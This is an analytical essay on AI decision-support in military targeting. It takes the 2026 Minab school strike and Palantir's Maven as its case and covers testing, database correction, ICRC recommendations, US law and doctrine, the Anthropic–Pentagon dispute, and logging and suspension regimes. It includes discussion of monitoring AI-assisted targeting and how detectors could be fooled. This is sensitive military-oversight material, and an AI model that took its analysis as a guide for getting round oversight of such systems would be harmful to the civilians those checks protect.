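A rule limiting AI to tested uses would have required someone to test whether Maven could recognise an outdated record. Developers could have mixed 100 entries for converted buildings, such as barracks that had become clinics, with ordinary entries and counted how many the software flagged. Nobody has published such a test, and Palantir's reply suggests that recognising outdated records was not among Maven's tasks. If Central Command had given its staff a list of the functions that had passed tests, they would have known that the software was not checking how old the records were. That would have saved the school only if a commander had then assigned someone to check. If Semafor's sources are right that AI had little to do with this target, limits on AI would have made no difference.

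Checking against an independent source had the best chance of preventing the strike. A recent satellite photograph would have shown the separate entrance and the playground. Reuters, with the benefit of hindsight, found the school in Iranian business listings. But the analyst had noted the change in 2019, so the US military had the correct information seven years before the strike. The note never reached the people who needed it.

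At five minutes per target, searching maps and listings for 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, so ten analysts could do the check in little more than one working day. A hurried search in a foreign language might still have missed the school. Comparing a photograph of the site from before the wall was built with one from that month would have been more reliable, and a force that chooses when to start a war can arrange to have recent photographs.

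It is less clear that more time would have helped. The base was a deliberate target, so staff could have examined it in any earlier year, and reviewers did examine the building more than once. Another half hour with the same database entry would probably have produced the same answer. Time did matter, though, if the order for a large assault really came only days before the war, because staff then had little opportunity to request and study new images of every site. On the first day, Central Command could have struck the ships and the buildings it was sure about and held back the buildings with old files. A surprise attack loses some of its effect if the enemy can empty the remaining buildings, but that loss would have been small for a single building whose military use nobody had recently confirmed.

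Reviewers also had no effective way to stop the strike. The analyst's note from 2019 should have put the target on hold until someone resolved the question, but it was stored in a separate tool and could not affect the target's file. The people who reportedly warned commanders in 2026 doubted the data behind many targets at once, and a hold on all of them might have postponed much of the opening attack. An expiry date on each record would be more practical. If commanders had been barred from approving any fixed target whose latest image was more than a year old, the school's file would have gone back to an analyst along with every other neglected file. This would work only if the analyst had to describe the building's current use, not just confirm that it was still there.

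According to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility can judge whether the law allows an attack on such a facility, but has no particular reason to suspect that the site has a playground. Erfan reports that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site, after cuts that reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Such a specialist might have asked who used the building. But staff of the wider programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran.

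### The changes to Maven and what they leave unfixed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity around targets and strengthened the procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating their files before a strike. Palantir says the new functions can catch inaccuracies "that human review missed".

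These changes address the right problem. A system that compared the entry for a naval facility with a recent photograph and a business directory would have had a good chance of flagging the school. The open-source material matters most, because reassessing the old file alone could have repeated the mistake.

But nobody has published how often the new flags are right. If Maven flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to resolve each flag, that would add 100 hours of work. A staff preparing for an attack the next morning might dismiss most of the flags unread. An enemy can also exploit the new sources by listing a barracks online as a school. Investigators would have to look for other signs of civilian use, such as children arriving in the morning, before accepting the listing.

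Staff may also assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike. Some people at Central Command reportedly made this mistake before Minab, when Maven could not yet flag outdated records. The mistake is more tempting now that it can. The force needs to measure how many outdated records the software misses and show the result to the officers who rely on it.

Above all, Maven cannot correct the official database. If it flags a clinic that MIDB lists as a barracks, an analyst can remove the clinic from that day's plan, but the MIDB entry stays the same. A month later, another headquarters using a different tool could draw up a list from the same database, and the clinic would again appear as a barracks. Like the analyst in 2019, this one would have noticed the mistake but recorded it somewhere other than the official entry.

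Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that linking the databases and adding more AI would reduce such errors. Links would help, provided they carry corrections as readily as targets. Letting software rewrite official entries on its own would be risky, because one faulty update could mislabel many clinics as barracks. A safer arrangement would send every confirmed flag to the DIA as a request for correction, give a named analyst a deadline to answer it, and put the site on hold in every system until then. Shanahan's account suggests that the military has too few people to process these requests.

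The investigation remains unpublished, so it is also hard to judge whether the changes match the causes of the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In July, Cohen reported that military leaders had not ordered the standard third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. That stage could help establish what information the earlier reviewers had and why they left the entry unchanged.

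## Who sets the limits and how they are enforced

The consequences for a force that ignores a limit on AI decision-support systems depend largely on who set the limit. These limits come from military doctrine, treaties, contracts or the recommendations of the International Committee of the Red Cross. US doctrine, for example, makes target vetting optional, so officers can skip it without disobeying an order, even if the strike that follows breaches international law.

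### Which constraints are already law

The wording of the ICRC's sixteen recommendations is a rough guide to their legal force, though some of the strongest wording is not based on a treaty. Users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, because the ICRC considers this part of the existing duty to verify targets. The ICRC says only that armed forces "should consider" tactical patience, because IHL sets no minimum time for deliberation.

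| Constraint | ICRC's wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs against other sources | "must" | Follows from the duty to verify targets |
| Legal review | "must" for systems involved in the use of weapons, "should consider" for others | Article 36, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| No harm to the treatment of detainees | "must" | Follows from the Geneva Conventions, which bind every state |
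| No use in nuclear command and control | "must never" | The ICRC's position; no treaty contains the ban |
| No target lists for autonomous weapons that attack people | "must not" | The ICRC's position; no treaty contains the ban |
| Use only for tested tasks and contexts | "should" | Recommendation |
| Time for deliberation | "should consider" | Recommendation |
| After-action review and suspension | "should" | Recommendation, though states must investigate suspected war crimes |

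A recommendation can still matter in law when a lawyer assesses what was feasible in a particular case. No rule requires a commander to spend half an hour on a file, but one who approves a strike on a warehouse in 20 seconds, when nothing prevented a longer look, has hardly done everything feasible to verify the target.

A state that breaches IHL owes reparation, and courts can convict people who commit war crimes. A state that neglects feasible precautions breaches IHL even if nobody meant any harm. The gap in the rules is therefore narrower than Crootof suggests in arguing that neither international nor US law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. The bigger problem is usually finding a court that can hear the case. The United States and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court, although the court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member. The UN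 mission that investigated the Minab strike could publish findings but could not order compensation.

### Whether existing law is enough

In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States have both argued that existing IHL is sufficient. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that the rules on targeting already govern such weapons and that a ban would be premature. This reasoning applies even more readily to decision support, because a person decides on every attack. The duty to verify a target is the same whether the tip came from a scout or a classifier. Rules written for today's software could also be out of date before enough states had ratified them.

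Austria, many other states, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General want a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC asks for much less on decision support. It wants states to start from IHL and reinforce it "where necessary" with legal instruments, operational guidance or policy, beginning with the uses most dangerous to people in war. Crootof goes further on accountability and proposes mechanisms to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, partly to give armed forces a lasting reason to take more care, whoever is in charge.

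Existing law covers what a commander has to determine, but not how many errors a classifier may make, how many files one reviewer may handle or how long a force must keep its records. Its standard of what is "feasible" is too vague to settle such questions. Military regulations are a better place for these details than a treaty, because a ministry can revise them when the software changes. A treaty would be more useful for the outright exclusions, which states are more likely to respect if their rivals accept them too.

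### Doctrine and procedures

An order is the quickest way to impose a limit, but the next commander can cancel it just as quickly. For example, a commander can require tomorrow that each reviewer handle no more than 16 nominations a shift, and can discipline staff who ignore the order.

The US programme to reduce civilian harm shows how easily this can happen. In August 2022 the Pentagon issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which Crootof says included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. The plan also aimed to reduce misidentification by countering confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. The Pentagon then adopted a formal policy and hired about 166 people. According to Crootof, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. Congress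 had written one of these institutions, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law, but requiring a centre by law doesn't guarantee it enough staff to do its work.

The plan put civilian-harm specialists in headquarters, though it was not a set of rules for AI. After the cuts, reportedly no specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

Since then the Pentagon has tried to remove limits on AI that are stricter than the law. In January 2026 Hegseth directed it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. President Trump has said that a human will always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reports, but that promise does not cover how carefully the human decides.

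The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Maven's planning tools do not fire weapons, so they largely fall outside it. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate armed services subcommittee, told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

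Extending the directive to decision support would close part of this gap. But the directive does not define "appropriate", so the Pentagon would still have to decide what an officer must do before approving a nomination.

Britain's rules are wider in scope. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, and makes named senior officers responsible for its risks. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so the principle now applies to software much like that used in the Iran war. But NATO cannot discipline a member state's officers, and published principles are poor evidence of what a staff does in practice. An ally has more leverage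 when it controls something the attacker needs. A state that is party to Additional Protocol I could withhold intelligence or air bases until it learns how its partner checks targets.

### Supplier contracts and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can restrict how a military uses their software, through the contract and sometimes through the software itself. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude has shown that these restrictions can be weak when the customer objects.

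Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a product from its systems. The department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

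The government argues that it can't depend on a model whose maker restricts its use. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a majority of the appeals court in Washington agreed that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. The government's position also has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government that misuses its armed forces but have no such power over a company.

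Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate fundamental rights. It told the courts that the government had punished it for its views and misused a national security law.

So far the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News reports that she thought the law was not written to guard against a supplier that openly sets limits and honestly enforces them.

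On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

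A final victory for Anthropic would do little to limit decision support. The two prohibitions, on autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans, do not cover a military staff that uses a language model to rank targets in Iran while an officer approves each strike.

Crootof also doubts that companies are a reliable check. Military suppliers usually gain by playing up what their products can do, and they are indemnified against product liability, so the harm from defects falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. She takes Anthropic's warning about reliability seriously because it went against the company's commercial interest. A supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network, and the Pentagon can replace one that objects.

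The judges' worry about sudden shutdowns is reasonable, because a model that stopped working during an air raid could get pilots killed. A contract could rule out remote cut-offs and require months of notice before any change. The Pentagon could also ask each supplier which uses its product is unreliable for, and keep control of its operations by setting the limits itself.

### What Congress can require

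Congress can compel the Pentagon to act by passing a law or attaching conditions to the Pentagon's funding. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Congress could make part of that money depend on published test results.

Hearings are a much weaker tool. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, six months after the Minab strike, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. This appears to have been the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a body of the House of Representatives that cannot act on bills. The five witnesses listed for the hearing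 came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir. Commission members could gather criticism and put documents on the record, including the ICRC's submission and Abraham's article on Lavender, but they could not question the people who run the systems.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and protection for civilians. The most informative answers would be numbers, such as the median time reviewers spend on a file and the share of target nominations they reject.

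The most relevant legislation is a clause in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill for 2027. It would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, or write new guidelines, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that these include systems for target development, weaponeering and recommending engagements. These categories would cover most of what Maven does in targeting.

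Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another as they work, whereas it is almost impossible to find out how an AI system reached its decision. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, also favours oversight, but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. His concern applies mainly to limits written into a statute. The committee's clause leaves the content of the rules to the Pentagon, which could update them at any time but could also make them very permissive.

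A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's July article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Support for some limits crosses party lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned the Senate and House armed services committees that federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. Its signatories, who include former legal and AI officials from the Army and the Pentagon, echoed a call by JD Vance, the Republican vice president. But such proposals mostly concern weapons, and Congress could adopt them without changing how officers review a list of nominations.

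A new text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The committee's clause will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted law includes it.

### International declarations

UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, made the request that prompted the ICRC's submission. It also affirmed that international law applies to military AI. Russia voted against the resolution. A follow-up resolution a year later provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Such resolutions do not bind states, but repeated votes can show which rules most governments accept.

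The Netherlands and South Korea launched a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles. China declined to sign, as did the United States, which began the Iran campaign just over three weeks later.

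In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have joined. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration expressly includes decision-support systems. States that join agree that they should test their systems, train users to resist automation bias and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are close to the ICRC's list, but the declaration is not legally binding, and no inspector checks whether a state complies.

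Rival states agree most widely on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. Their statement is much narrower than the exclusion the ICRC wants, because it does not stop either country from using AI in early warning and communications.

Declarations can at least give allies a common vocabulary and a standard to cite when a partner does not meet it. They are least useful against a government that wants fewer limits, as the US refusal to sign at A Coruña shows.

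### After-action reviews and the logs they need

In its sixteenth recommendation, the ICRC recommends that armed forces carry out "timely and objective" reviews of their own use of AI after the event. The reviews should cover whether the system worked as intended, how reliable its outputs were in context and how people responded to them. They should also cover how using the system affected civilians, the natural environment and the users' ability to comply with international humanitarian law.

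If the force struck the warehouse and later learned that families had been sleeping there, investigators would need to reconstruct what the software had produced and what each person had seen. They could do this only if the system had kept a log at the time.

| What the log should contain | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Input data, with dates and origins | Whether an old or copied record caused the error |
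| Software version, alert threshold and any written prompt | Whether this was the system that had passed the tests |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | Whether a warning was visible |
| When the reviewer opened and approved the file, and which images they opened | Whether anyone could have examined the evidence |
| Rejections and holds, with reasons | Whether somebody raised a doubt and who received it |
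| Later findings about the site | Whether the classification was right |

For a language model, the log has to include the answer, because the same question may produce a different one the next day. Text takes up little space, but drone video takes up far more, so a force might keep only the footage from the hours around each nomination. It should also keep rejected nominations, because without them investigators can't count how many valid targets the reviewers turned away.

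The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. After an air strike the attacker may have nobody on the ground, and an image of a collapsed roof won't show who was underneath. If a force investigates only the strikes that journalists or relatives complain about, it will miss errors in places nobody can reach. It should also examine a random sample of strikes, using witnesses, local records and new images.

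Objective review is also difficult to achieve because the recommendation assigns it to users. Officers who chose a target have an interest in finding that the choice was sound. A separate team with its own access to the logs and a commander outside the targeting staff would be more credible. Reviewers will be less frank if every admission can end a career, which is why many countries keep air accident investigations separate from disciplinary proceedings. A force could do the same for honest mistakes while still sending suspected crimes to prosecutors.

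### Suspending a system during a campaign

The ICRC wants forces to have a process for suspending a system when reviews reveal a problem with reliability, compliance or safety, and for keeping it suspended until it has been modified, re-tested and re-reviewed. The ICRC does not specify how many errors should trigger a suspension. A force should decide this before a war, because during a campaign there will always be a reason to keep using the system.

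Under a simple rule, an independent team could investigate a random sample of 100 new nominations each week, and the force would suspend the system whenever the team found five or more mistakes. Suppose tests found that 2 per cent of the system's nominations were wrong. If it still performs as tested, the rule will wrongly suspend it in about one week in 20. If the error rate has risen to 8 per cent, the team will find at least five mistakes in about 91 per cent of weeks. One school or hospital among the nominations should be enough to suspend the function that nominated it, at least until staff know whether the same fault affects other files.

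How much a suspension slows a campaign depends on how much the staff can do without the software. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign. If they could have prepared a quarter as many by hand, which is an assumption, suspending the software for three days would have postponed 765 strikes, or about 6 per cent of the campaign's total. If the fault affected only buildings in towns, and these made up a fifth of the targets, a three-day suspension limited to those buildings would have postponed at most 204 strikes.

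A postponed strike on a barracks usually happens three days later, though the enemy may use the time to move troops or equipment out. Mobile launchers may escape altogether. Missile-defence crews cannot just switch their software off, so they need a manual mode or a second system before anyone suspends it. A suspension can also endanger civilians if the same software warns crews about people near a target. Developers should therefore make it possible to stop target nominations while leaving those alerts on.

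A force also needs a fallback for when it suspends a model. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for the removal of Claude, almost five times the length of the Iran campaign, and was still completing the move in September. It had less reason to hurry because it was replacing a supplier rather than repairing a dangerous fault. Even so, officers will hesitate to suspend a model if half their tools stop working without it. If a fault came with an update, keeping the last approved version ready to run would cut the delay to hours. For older faults, staff would have to work by hand, which they can do only if they have practised.

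### Why outsiders can rarely check

Arms-control methods that work for missiles are hard to apply to decision support, in large part because outsiders can't see how a system is set up or used. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not an alert threshold. Within minutes, a force could halve its review times or connect a detector to a target list, and nobody outside the headquarters would notice.

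Secrecy makes checking harder still. Toh and Ayoub write that the US military's inventories of AI systems are secret, and that basic facts about which systems it is adopting and how well they work are often hidden from Congress and the public. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy who learned how to fool a detector would do so. But an enemy would gain little from knowing how many systems the Pentagon suspended last year, or what share of the errors planted to test its reviewers were caught.

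Groups that record casualties can establish who died in a strike, but usually not whether software nominated the target. A court may have the power to demand the software's logs, but a government can resist on national security grounds.

Inspectors with security clearance, perhaps working for Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general, could check much more by comparing a random sample of logs with the figures the military reports. To guard against later changes, the force could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and give it to the inspectors, since any change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. But the fingerprint would not prove that the original entries were honest. An officer who opened the drone video without watching it would leave the same record as one who watched it, so inspectors would also need to interview reviewers and test them with planted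 errors.
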